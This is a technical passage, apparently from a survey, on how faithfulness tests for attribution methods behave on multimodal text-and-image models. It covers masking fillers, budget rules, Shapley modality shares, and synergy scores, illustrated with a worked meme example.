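Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the hidden area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on one explainer's masks, without any pixel values from the photographs, identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

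The same could happen with memes. If an explainer tends to mark animals in "mean" memes and captions in harmless ones, the holes will be in different places for the two classes. A retrained classifier could then predict the right label from the position of the hole, even if every useful pixel is gone. Its accuracy would stay high, so the heatmaps would look worse than they are.

Rong and colleagues describe the problem with *mutual information*, written *I*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. With *C* for the class, *M* for the mask and *x′* for the masked picture:

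*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*x′*; *C* given *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* given *x′*)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the masked picture. If the filler is a flat colour, the mask is easy to see in the picture, so the third term is almost zero and barely offsets the second.

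To make the hidden area harder to detect, they replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Because a neighbour may also be missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

With this filler, the ranking of eight explainers depended less on whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels were hidden first. The rank correlation between the rankings from the two orders (1 means identical, 0 means no relation) rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore omit retraining and call their method ROAD, for "remove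 and debias". Evaluating one explainer this way took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes.

Agreement between tests is useful, but it does not show that the shared ranking is correct. Replacing scattered hidden pixels with the average of their neighbours removes little information, because neighbouring pixels are alike. Over a large hidden block, averaging produces a smooth area that takes its colours from the block's edge, and this has drawbacks similar to those of a strong blur.

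The shape of the mask can affect the result even when it reveals nothing about the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two kinds of random mask. The retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed half of each picture as scattered pixels, but 28% accurate when they removed half as a single rectangle. A heatmap of random rectangles would therefore have appeared far more faithful than one of random pixels, although neither depended on the classifier.

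Song and colleagues also blurred the heatmaps of real explainers. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Some of this improvement may be genuine, since averaging can make a noisy measurement more accurate. The random masks are clearer evidence that compact shapes have an advantage. For a fair comparison on the skunk meme, the random patches should form a block if the heatmap's patches do.

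### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher and colleagues suggest a correction that takes much less computation. They combined five replacements, four sizes of image region and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank a group of common explainers on 100 photographs. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the explainers when the most important regions were hidden first, and 23 when the least important were hidden first. In one example with three explainers, Integrated Gradients came first in the deletion test when the hidden regions were filled from other training photographs, and last when a diffusion model filled them.

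They then subtracted one area from the other. Hiding the lowest-ranked regions first produces the same images as an insertion test run in reverse, so the result equals insertion minus deletion, the score that Ky and colleagues use. Blücher and colleagues call it the *symmetric relevance gain*. With this score, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbours in the lower part of the list.

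The subtraction removes the effect of random masking. Let *R* be the area under the curve for a random ranking. The greatest possible gain over random is *R* for deletion and 1 − *R* for insertion, so the two limits add up to 1 whatever the replacement. If a replacement disrupts the classifier badly, *R* is low, and a good explainer has little room to beat random in the deletion test but plenty in the insertion test.

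Picard and colleagues tested the score with 10 replacements and 12 explainers on a ResNet-50, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion alone. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues used only replacements that remove relatively little information. The longer list of explainers may also have contributed, because it contains more pairs with similar scores, which can easily swap ranks.

The two-pixel example supports Picard and colleagues. For a linear model, the same ranking wins on both insertion and deletion with any given replacement, so subtracting one score from the other can't remove the replacement's effect on which ranking wins. When the replacement is zero, insertion minus deletion, summed over the steps, is 1.8 for B first and 1.2 for A first. With black, it is 5.8 for B first and 13.2 for A first, so A first wins instead. The subtraction corrects for replacements that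 raise or lower every explainer's curve, but not for those that favor one explainer over another.

### Hiding less, or training for it

If large masks cause the problem, the tester can use small ones. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models that take text and images. They hid or restored the 10, 20 and 30% of the picture that an explainer ranked highest, and measured the change in the log-probability of a word in the model's caption. They chose these sizes so that the ranking would affect the result before large masks or an unnatural filler dominated it. The three explainers they compared came in the same order at every mask size, on all four models and in both tests.

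The argument for small budgets applies only to deletion. An insertion test at 10% restores a tenth of the image and leaves the other 90% masked, which is the kind of input small budgets are meant to avoid. To test sufficiency while keeping most of the image intact, the tester would have to hide the *lowest*-ranked 10% and check that the score stays high.

Small deletions require no extra computation, but they can leave important evidence visible. If the skunk fills 20% of the picture, a 10% budget hides at most half of it, and the classifier may still recognise the skunk from the rest. The score then barely changes, even though the heatmap is right.

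Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine small masks with training. They fine-tune the classifier on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the whole. During the test, they hide a random selection of the marked features, up to the same share, and repeat this with different selections. If the limit is 10% of a grid of 576 patches and the rationale has 100 patches, the tester can hide at most 57 of them at a time. The training masks do not depend on any explainer, so the classifier can't learn an explainer's typical outlines from them, and the same fine-tuned classifier can be used to test every explainer.

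*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids large masks by hiding only one patch at a time, using a classifier trained on images with one patch missing. It ranks 23 explainers by comparing how far the score falls when each patch is hidden with the heatmap's ranking of the patches. But if any one of a skunk's patches is enough to identify the animal, hiding a single patch barely changes the score, and the test can't detect that the patches matter as a group.

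Both methods need a classifier trained for the test, so the tester may be evaluating a different model from the one in use. The same objection applies to ROAR and to masked fine-tuning for text. Zheng and colleagues call their classifier a surrogate model, and their approach takes far less computation than ROAR.

### What carries over when text is present

The evidence in this section about image replacements comes from classifiers that take only images, except for the small-budget results of Liang and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues tested both images and text, but separately.

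The image-only results carry over exactly to late fusion, which averages an image score and a text score. If the text stays whole, masking the image changes only the image score, so the average moves by half as much. The differences between image heatmaps' results also halve, so the heatmaps rank the same as they do for the image model alone. A replacement that favors the wrong explainer for the image model will therefore also favor it in late fusion.

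In early fusion, the text can change the filler's effect on the classifier. A black square might have little effect beside a neutral sentence but suggest censorship beside an insult. This complicates the use of Picard and colleagues' replacement image, because an image that produces features near zero with one sentence may not do so with another. The tester would have to optimise either a new image for each text or a single image over many texts, and the single image would be neutral only on average.

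The tester should also measure strangeness on the features of the text and image together, because a blurred lawn and the words "love the way you smell today" may each resemble something in the training data while their combination does not. ROAR has another weakness with text-and-image classifiers, because a network retrained without the marked patches can learn to rely on the text.

### What to report

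A published ranking should include enough detail for another tester to reproduce the masked images. For a flat colour, this means the exact value and whether the tester applied it before or after rescaling the pixels. For a blur, it means σ as a share of the picture's width, and for inpainting, the name of the generator and its settings. The report should also state the budgets, the patch size and how the tester handled the text. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues name inconsistent configurations as an obstacle to comparing explainers and offer a shared platform for testing them.

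The tester should choose several replacements before seeing any results, including one that removes a lot of information and one that keeps the image looking fairly natural. The report should give the ranking under each replacement, because averaging the scores would hide any disagreement. This table shows a possible format, with invented areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) for three explainers of a meme classifier.

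| Replacement | Explainer P | Explainer Q | Explainer R | Random blocks | Score with the whole image masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean colour | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 9% of width | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Dropped tokens | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

All three explainers beat the random blocks with every replacement, and P always comes first. Q beats R with the mean colour but loses to R with the other two replacements. The tester can therefore report P as the winner on this classifier but should leave Q and R unranked.

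## Ranking words and image patches on one scale

To mask a whole rationale, the tester has to decide how many words and how many patches it contains. The skunk meme has six words, while LLaVA-1.5 cuts a picture into 576 patches. If the tester ranks all 582 pieces together and takes the top 1%, the result could be the six words and no patches. If the explainer scores patches higher than words, even the top 20%, which is 116 pieces, may not include a single word. With longer texts, the top 20% can instead be all text, because a question with several answer options can have about as many tokens as the picture has patches.

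One cause is that many explainers calculate scores from attention or gradients, which can be larger for one modality than for the other. Another is that words and patches differ in size. "Smell" is one word, but the skunk may cover 100 patches, so each patch gets a small part of the animal's importance. Dividing the image into smaller patches lowers these scores further, even if the classifier relies on the skunk as much as before.

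### Three budget rules

Suppose the picture has only 24 patches and the budget is 20%, or six of the 30 pieces. An explainer scores "smell" at 0.50, "love" at 0.30, "today" at 0.25, "way" and "you" at 0.20 each, and "the" at 0.15. The four skunk patches score 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and each lawn patch scores at most 0.04.

| Budget rule | Words in the rationale | Patches in the rationale |
|---|---|---|
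| 20% of each modality | "smell" | four of the skunk, one of the lawn |
| Top 20% of a joint ranking | all six | none |
| The same, with patch scores multiplied by 20 | none | four of the skunk, two of the lawn |
| Budget divided by each modality's measured effect | "smell", "love", "today" | three of the skunk |

Taking the same percentage of words and of patches avoids the problem of scale, because it uses only the order within each modality. But it discards the explainer's information about the relative importance of the two modalities. The rationale must contain five patches even if the classifier doesn't use the picture.

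A joint ranking tests the balance between text and image. In the table, multiplying the patch scores by 20 replaces an all-text rationale with an all-image one, although the order within each modality stays the same. The test is fair only if the explainer's scores for words and patches are meant to be comparable.

Sometimes the two modalities share a natural unit, such as time. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) studies speech recognition from sound and video, and one of its models receives 50 audio features and 25 video features per second. It masks two audio features at a time, so each mask covers 0.04 seconds in either modality. Words and patches have no common unit, so the last rule in the table measures how much each modality affects the prediction and divides the budget accordingly.

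### Masking a whole modality

The tester can measure these effects with *whole-modality masking*, which hides all the words, all the patches, or both. For the skunk meme, invented scores might be:

| What the classifier receives | Score for "mean" |
|---|---|
| Text and picture | 0.90 |
| Text with a blank picture | 0.30 |
| Picture with every word masked | 0.25 |
| Blank picture with every word masked | 0.15 |

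Masking the picture lowers the score by 0.60 and masking the text lowers it by 0.65. Together that makes 1.25, but the full and empty memes differ by only 0.75. The Shapley value divides the 0.75 between the two modalities. It starts from the empty meme, restores the modalities in each possible order, and averages how much each one adds:

text = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.15) + (0.90 − 0.25)] = 0.40

image = ½ × [(0.25 − 0.15) + (0.90 − 0.30)] = 0.35

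The text's share is 0.40 / 0.75 = 53% and the image's is 47%. Of six places, the text gets 3.2 and the image 2.8, which round to three each. The image adds 0.10 when the tester restores it first and 0.60 when the text is already there. The difference of 0.50 is a joint effect of the two modalities, and the Shapley value gives each modality half of any such effect, as Hasić and colleagues point out.

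These shares depend on the replacement. Suppose the tester blurs the picture instead of blanking it, and the score is 0.50 with the text and 0.20 without it. The image's value then falls to ½ × [(0.25 − 0.20) + (0.90 − 0.50)] = 0.225, and its share to 32%. The rationale would now contain two patches instead of three, even though the classifier and the meme are the same.

If a model accepts any prompt, the tester can avoid fillers by leaving out one input altogether. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) also removed any mention of the missing input from the instructions. They asked ten models to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. In 38% of cases, neither input alone produced the same set of genres as both together. However, the method counts even one extra genre as a change and doesn't measure the size of changes, so it can't show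 what share of a budget each input should get.

A modality's Shapley value can also be negative. *Lluna* (2026), which presents a model designed to work with missing inputs, reports an average of −0.007 for subtitles on one dataset, in units of log-probability, and positive values for sound and video. A negative share can't be used to set a budget, and a value this close to zero is best treated as no measurable effect.

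Like the rescaled scores, shares are unreliable when masking everything barely changes the score. *MM-SHAP* gives the example of a model that judges whether a caption matches a picture. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, the model correctly answers that they don't match. It gives the same answer when the tester deletes the picture, so the picture appears not to matter in a test based on accuracy. Probabilities are more sensitive than accuracy, but they may also barely change.

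### Adding up the pieces with MM-SHAP

*MM-SHAP*, by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, calculates a Shapley value, φ, for every word and patch instead of one for each modality. Forty pieces can be combined in about a trillion ways, so the method samples 2*p* + 1 combinations for *p* pieces, or 81 in this case. It then adds up the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs:

text share = sum of |φ| over words / sum of |φ| over words and patches

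Summing absolute values detects the use of the picture even when masking the whole picture doesn't change the score. If one patch raises the score by 0.10 and another lowers it by 0.10, their net effect is zero, but together they add 0.20 to the picture's total. The share therefore measures how strongly the model responds to each modality, not how much each one supports the prediction.

On captions that matched their pictures, the text share was 50.3% for CLIP and 35.5% for LXMERT. It was 63.4% for a version of ALBEF, which processes text and image separately before combining them. For LXMERT on visual question answering, *MM-SHAP* found an almost even split, with 51.5% for text. When a whole modality was masked, however, LXMERT seemed to rely more on the question, since its accuracy was 31% without the picture and 8% without the question. *MM-SHAP* attributes this gap to the task, because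 the question usually reveals the type of answer.

*MM-SHAP* replaces words with mask tokens and sets the pixels in hidden patches to zero. LXMERT and ALBEF were both trained to predict masked words, so they had encountered mask tokens in training, but probably not blank patches. Some of LXMERT's large image share may therefore be a response to unfamiliar images. Repeating the measurement with a different replacement for the hidden patches would show how much. *Dr. SHAP-AV*, which sets hidden features to zero, acknowledges that this may not be the same as leaving them out, but argues that comparisons between models are still valid because the masking is always the same. However, two models can respond differently to the same zeros, as the two ResNet-50s did to flat patches of colour.

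Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to models that write their answers. Each input piece now has a separate Shapley value for every token of the output. They divide these values by the total size of all the values for that output token, so that each token counts equally, and then average over the output. They tested four models with seven billion parameters each, on 100 questions from VQA:

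| Model | Text share for the answer | Text share for an explanation given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% |

The text includes the question, so the high text shares don't show that these models mostly ignore the picture. The averaging can also hide some influence because positive and negative values cancel. A patch that makes one output token more likely and another less likely by the same amount counts as zero.

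### Totals and averages

Both versions of the method match the number of patches to the length of the text. The 2024 experiments mostly used 36 patches instead of 16 because the prompts were longer. Without this matching, each modality's share can depend heavily on how many pieces each modality has.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, show this for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treat each frame and each word as one piece, and calculate both the total for each modality and the average per piece. Two of the models they tested on 50 questions were FrozenBiLM, an older model that received 10 frames, and VideoLLaMA3, which received up to 180:

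| Measure | FrozenBiLM | VideoLLaMA3 |
|---|---|---|
| Video's share, from totals | 9% | 30% |
| Video's share, from averages per piece | 31% | 14% |
| Accuracy with the full input | 20% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the video masked | 20% | 44% |

VideoLLaMA3 relies more on video according to the totals but less according to the averages. Masking the whole video lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points, which supports the totals. The test is inconclusive for FrozenBiLM, whose accuracy was no better than guessing even before masking.

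In a masking test, totals suggest how to divide the masking budget between the modalities. Averages indicate what a joint ranking will look like, because it compares each frame or patch with single words. An image can account for half of the total but have no patch near the top of the ranking if its share is spread over many patches.

### Rescaling the patches with VTRACE

In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported this problem in explainers for models that reason before they answer. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two earlier explainers, IFR and FlashTrace, ranked no image patches among their top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking.

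A ranking with no patches at the top may be correct, because a model may need the option letters more than any single patch. But Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier explainers also miss visual evidence because they follow too few of the steps between the picture and the answer. A patch may influence an early word in the reasoning, which then influences later words and finally the answer.

The paper's own explainer, VTRACE, estimates how strongly each token influences every later one, after subtracting the average contribution of the token's modality. It then adds up the influence along all direct and indirect paths. In one picture, a police officer's cap was important evidence. The cap ranked 164th among 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest single path, and second by all paths combined.

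The last step, *calibration*, makes the scores of words and patches comparable. VTRACE replaces the image tokens, the words of the question, or both with padding, and measures how far the log-probability of the model's response falls. From these three falls, it calculates the two Shapley values in the same way as for the meme. It then multiplies every patch score by:

λ = (image value / text value) × (sum of word scores / sum of patch scores)

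After this, the total scores of the two modalities are in the same ratio as their Shapley values. VTRACE skips the step if either Shapley value is zero or negative. In the dog example, the final ranking had seven patches in the top ten.

Calibration does not divide the budget in the same ratio. In the meme with 24 patches, the word scores add up to 1.60. If the patch scores add up to 0.80, λ is (0.35 / 0.40) × (1.60 / 0.80) = 1.75, and the top skunk patch's score rises from 0.12 to 0.21. The top six pieces are then five words and one patch, because the image's 47% of the total score is spread over 24 patches. Dividing the six-piece budget directly in that ratio would select three patches.

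### How much calibration adds

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other explainers on six sets of visual reasoning problems, using the model Qwen3-VL-8B. VTRACE scored best on all six, in both image-only and joint tests. Compared with the strongest alternative on each set, its insertion area was on average 6.8% larger in the image-only test and 7.1% larger in the joint test. Its deletion area was 9.3% smaller in the image-only test and 18.0% smaller in the joint test.

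VTRACE's deletion area is larger in the image-only test than in the joint test. The intact text alone can't explain this difference, because rescaling sets the intact input to 1 and the fully masked input to 0 on every curve. A more likely reason is that the joint test can hide the question's most important words early, while visual evidence is often spread over many patches.

They also removed parts of VTRACE one at a time:

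| Version | Image-only insertion | Image-only deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the modality average | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without calibration | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Calibration can't affect the image-only results, because multiplying all patch scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. In the joint test, removing calibration lowers insertion by 0.008 and raises deletion by 0.013. Removing the indirect paths has a much larger effect, lowering insertion by 0.140 and raising deletion by 0.086.

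FlashTrace, the best of the earlier explainers in the joint test, averaged about 0.57 for insertion and 0.22 for deletion. Calibration, which puts words and patches on a common scale, thus accounts for roughly a fifth of VTRACE's lead on insertion and a third of its lead on deletion. These fractions are approximate because the averages in the ablation differ slightly from those in the main results. Most of the improvement comes from ranking the pieces better.

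Even this small gain is not fully independent evidence, because calibration and the test both measure how much less likely a fixed response becomes when tokens are hidden. This gives VTRACE an advantage over explainers that never mask anything. However, calibration replaces image tokens with padding, while the test blurs regions of the picture and uses padding only for words. Blurring usually preserves more of the picture's information, so calibration may overestimate how much hiding the image will matter in the test.

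A tester can examine the scale separately by repeating the joint test with several values of λ while keeping the order within each modality fixed. If the score hardly changes, the balance between words and patches matters little for that model. If another value scores much better than the explainer's own scale, the explainer's balance is wrong. The tester should also report how many words and patches each budget contains, because an explainer that ranks all the words first can score well on questions that the model can't answer without the text.

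## When text and image carry the same evidence, or only count together

Even when the rationale has the right number of words and patches, the effect of hiding them depends on how the classifier combines text and image. In the worked example with the skunk meme, hiding "smell" lowered the score by 0.55 and hiding the skunk lowered it by 0.60, but hiding both lowered it by only 0.70. With other classifiers, hiding just the word or just the animal changes nothing, while hiding both overturns the prediction.

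### Four toy classifiers

Suppose a meme has one key word and one key patch, and its other words and patches make no difference. Four simple classifiers all give the whole meme a score of 1, but they respond differently to masking:

| Classifier | Whole meme | Image masked | Text masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the score from each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
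| Text only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Both needed" is a case of *synergy*, where text and image together support the prediction more than the sum of their separate effects. "Either enough" is a case of *redundancy*, where each modality alone supports the prediction.

Masking only the image gives a score of 1 for both "either enough" and "text only". Yet a heatmap that marks the key patch is right about "either enough", which can recognise the patch, and wrong about "text only", which never uses the image. A separate run that masks only the text distinguishes the two, because the score stays at 1 for "either enough" and drops to 0 for "text only". The text run is not sufficient by itself, since it gives 0 for both "both needed" and "text only". Together, the two runs give a different pair of scores for each of the four classifiers.

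The last column, where the tester masks everything, is also necessary. Without it, a classifier that gives every input a score of 1, even a blank one, would look the same as "either enough".

One number summarises how the modalities combine:

interaction = *f*(whole) − *f*(image masked) − *f*(text masked) + *f*(both masked)

The interaction measures how much more the image adds when the text is visible than when the text is masked. It is +1 for "both needed", −1 for "either enough" and 0 for the other two. For the skunk meme with whole modalities masked, it is 0.50, which is the joint effect that the Shapley value split between text and image. The same formula works for any two pieces of evidence. For the word "smell" in the text and its printed copy in the picture, it gave 0.90 − 0.85 − 0.86 + 0.35 = −0.46, because either copy alone was nearly enough.

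A negative interaction can also occur without redundancy. Suppose a classifier associates "smell" with insults, and a picture of roses makes it less confident. It gives "mean" a score of 0.60 for the whole meme, 0.90 with the picture masked, 0.10 with the text masked and 0.10 with both masked. The interaction is −0.30, but the roses alone don't raise the score for "mean", so they can't replace the text as evidence. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) calls it *gating* when the context weakens a feature's effect without replacing it.

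Oh separates the two cases by checking whether the rest of the input alone restores at least half of the lost effect. The roses restore none of it. The printed copy of "smell" alone raises the score from 0.35 to 0.85, a gain of 0.50 that exceeds the 0.46 lost, so that case is redundancy. In tests on synthetic tables of numbers, the interaction value alone identified none of these cases correctly, while Oh's rules identified about three quarters of them. The rules have not had a comparable test on text and images.

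### Redundant data and redundant models

Javadov and colleagues, whose ten models answered with both inputs and with each alone, sorted the answers into much the same four groups. In percent, the results were:

| Task | Only the text reproduces the answer | Only the image does | Either does | Neither does alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 25.5 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 38.0 |
| Parity of a function | 17.9 | 0.9 | 80.9 | 0.2 |
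| Maximum flow in a network | 28.7 | 5.8 | 54.6 | 10.9 |

In the parity and maximum-flow problems, the text and the image contain the same information. But either version alone was enough to reproduce the answer in only 54.6% of the maximum-flow cases. A tester therefore can't assume that a model treats text and image as interchangeable just because they contain the same information. The model may read one version much better than the other.

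Asking the model is also not a reliable substitute for masking. When Javadov and colleagues asked models what each input alone would have led to, the replies implied that either input would have been enough in 88.3% of the maximum-flow cases.

The experiment never withholds both inputs, so a model that gives the same answer regardless of the input would count as "either does", like the classifier that scores every input 1. This could inflate the 80.9% for parity, which has few possible answers.

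### The tennis racket and the flat curve

In May 2026, Ky and colleagues argued that redundancy makes single-modality tests unreliable. Their opening example is a photograph with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" Instead of a heatmap, they used a hand-drawn box around the racket, which they treated as a perfect explanation. The deletion curve stayed nearly flat when they masked the picture, so the explanation scored poorly. Chefer and colleagues had remarked in 2021 that a model can often answer from the remaining modality.

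More generally, if a model is fully confident and can answer from either modality alone, its score stays at 1 however much of the image the tester masks, as long as the text is left intact. The area under the deletion curve is then 1, which is the worst possible result. The area under the insertion curve is also 1, which is the best possible result, because the model has the full text from the start. Every heatmap, including a random one, gets these two scores.

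The toy case "either enough" confirms this argument, but the tennis racket is weaker evidence because a box drawn by a person is a standard of plausibility, not faithfulness. If the model answered "yes" from the question alone, it did not rely on the racket, and the flat curve correctly shows that the box is an unfaithful explanation. Ky and colleagues themselves warn against judging explanations by human expectations.

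The curve could also be flat for reasons unrelated to the text. The tester's blur may leave the racket recognisable, or the model may infer the answer from a player and a court elsewhere in the picture. Replacing the racket with realistic background would help separate these explanations. If the model then answers "no", the original mask probably left too much visible. If it still answers "yes", the evidence must be in the question or the rest of the picture.

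Some evidence suggests that questions of this kind often need no image. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with and without the image, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the three models that Ky and colleagues used. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy was 84.9% with the image and 74.2% without. On MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions chosen to require the image, it was 52.4% with and 40.2% without. These figures are consistent with both "either enough" and "text only", because in both cases the model can answer without the image.

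Masking the text would normally distinguish the two cases, but in question answering it also removes the question the model has to answer. The "text masked" column of the toy table is therefore much easier to fill for a meme classifier than for a question-answering model.

### Why image and text rankings disagree

Ky and colleagues compared eight explainers and a random ranking on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5. They used MMStar, CVBench and RePOPE (a version of POPE with corrected labels), three datasets designed to discourage answers from the text alone. They ranked the nine methods separately on an image test and a text test, scoring each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area.

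To compare the two rankings, they used *Kendall's tau*. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Nine methods form 36 pairs:

| Data | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | −0.06 | 17 | 19 |
| RePOPE | 0.22 | 22 | 14 |
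| MMStar | 0.50 | 27 | 9 |

Ky and colleagues conclude that redundancy causes the image and text tests to contradict each other. The tests do disagree, but there are other possible causes. An explainer can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, in which case two sound tests should disagree about it. In Chefer and colleagues' experiment on LXMERT, for instance, attention rollout did slightly better than chance on images and worse than chance on text.

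For Qwen2.5-VL, the image scores of all nine methods lay between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets, so their order was mostly noise. On RePOPE, the random ranking had an unexplained text score of −0.633 for LLaVA-1.5, which casts doubt on that model's other text scores on the dataset. Nine methods are also too few to measure agreement precisely. Even the tau of 0.50 on MMStar could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08).

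Two studies of information use give a partial check on the redundancy explanation. Fang and colleagues and Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, both use *partial information decomposition*. This method takes the information that the inputs give about a model's answers over a whole dataset and divides it into four parts: what text and image both supply, what only the text supplies, what only the image supplies, and what only the combination supplies. These parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle an even yes/no question. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Fang and colleagues found:

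| Dataset | Redundant | Text only | Image only | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| MMStar | below 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Xiu and colleagues also found little redundancy in 26 models on four datasets, including POPE. The comparison between POPE and MMStar partly supports Ky and colleagues, because the rankings agreed better on MMStar, which had less redundancy. But a quarter of the pairs on MMStar were still in opposite orders, even though there was almost no redundancy to explain it.

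This check is indirect because redundancy averaged over a dataset doesn't show that either the text or the image alone is enough for a particular picture. Xiu and colleagues also masked a modality with random noise in the model's internal representation, rather than with blur or padding.

Results from Yuan and colleagues also suggest that image tests are not always erratic on MMStar. Subtracting their deletion areas from their insertion areas gives two rankings of eight explainers, one from masking only the image and one from masking both the image and the text. The rankings agree on 25 of 28 pairs of explainers. Both tests mask the image, so some agreement is expected, and the model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was a newer one. Still, an image test that measured only noise probably would not have produced such a similar ranking.

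### From four scores to a synergy score

Ky and colleagues propose to measure the interaction between the marked words and the marked patches. At each budget, the tester hides the top-ranked patches, the top-ranked words, and both:

synergy in deletion = *f*(both hidden) − *f*(patches hidden) − *f*(words hidden) + *f*(nothing hidden)

This equals the two separate falls added together, minus the joint fall. For the skunk rationale in the worked example, it is 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.90 = 0.45. A second version starts from a fully masked input and restores the same pieces:

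synergy in insertion = *f*(both restored) − *f*(patches restored) − *f*(words restored) + *f*(nothing restored)

Ky and colleagues average each version over their 11 budgets, then average the two results. Each budget needs six runs of the model, and the whole and empty inputs need one run each, so one heatmap takes 68 runs.

The score approximates the *Shapley interaction index*, which extends the Shapley value from single pieces to pairs. For pieces *i* and *j*, and a set *S* of other pieces that are visible at the same time, the index uses the same four scores:

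Δ(*S*) = *f*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S* with *j*) + *f*(*S*)

The index is a weighted average of Δ(*S*) over every possible *S*. With *n* pieces in total and |*S*| pieces in *S*, the weight of each *S* is:

weight = |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!

These weights give every size of *S* the same total influence. With two pieces, *S* is empty, so the index equals the interaction in the toy table.

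*Faith-Shap* (2022) reports that Grabisch and Roubens proved this is the only index that meets a particular set of conditions and gives the ordinary Shapley value for single pieces. One condition is that a piece has no interactions if it always adds the same amount. However, the index does not divide the model's whole score exactly among the pieces and pairs.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) describes a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) interprets the signs the same way and adds that zero means no interaction *on average*. Two pieces can reinforce each other in some contexts and replace each other in others, and these effects may cancel out.

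An exact calculation over about 2,000 words and patches would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ runs. The synergy score uses only two contexts, one with all the other pieces visible (deletion) and one with all of them hidden (insertion).

To check this shortcut, Ky and colleagues merged the pieces of each of 200 text-and-image pairs into eight groups: the top patches, the top words, and six groups that each mixed background patches and words. Eight groups have only 256 combinations, so the researchers could compute the index exactly. This took an average of 281 seconds per pair, compared with 11 seconds for their score. The rank correlation between the index and the score was 0.92.

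Part of this correlation arises because the two scores share terms. With eight groups, *S* can contain from zero to six of them, and each of these seven sizes has a weight of one seventh. The synergy score uses sizes zero and six, which carry two sevenths of the weight in the exact index. A correlation of 0.92 still shows that the shortcut approximates the index well, but not that the index measures faithfulness. The correlation was almost as high (0.90) when the "top" pieces came from a random ranking.

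### What the benchmark found

The table gives the average synergy scores over all three datasets and models, with the standard deviation between inputs:

| Explainer | Synergy score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 |
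| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Random ranking | 0.073 | 0.10 |

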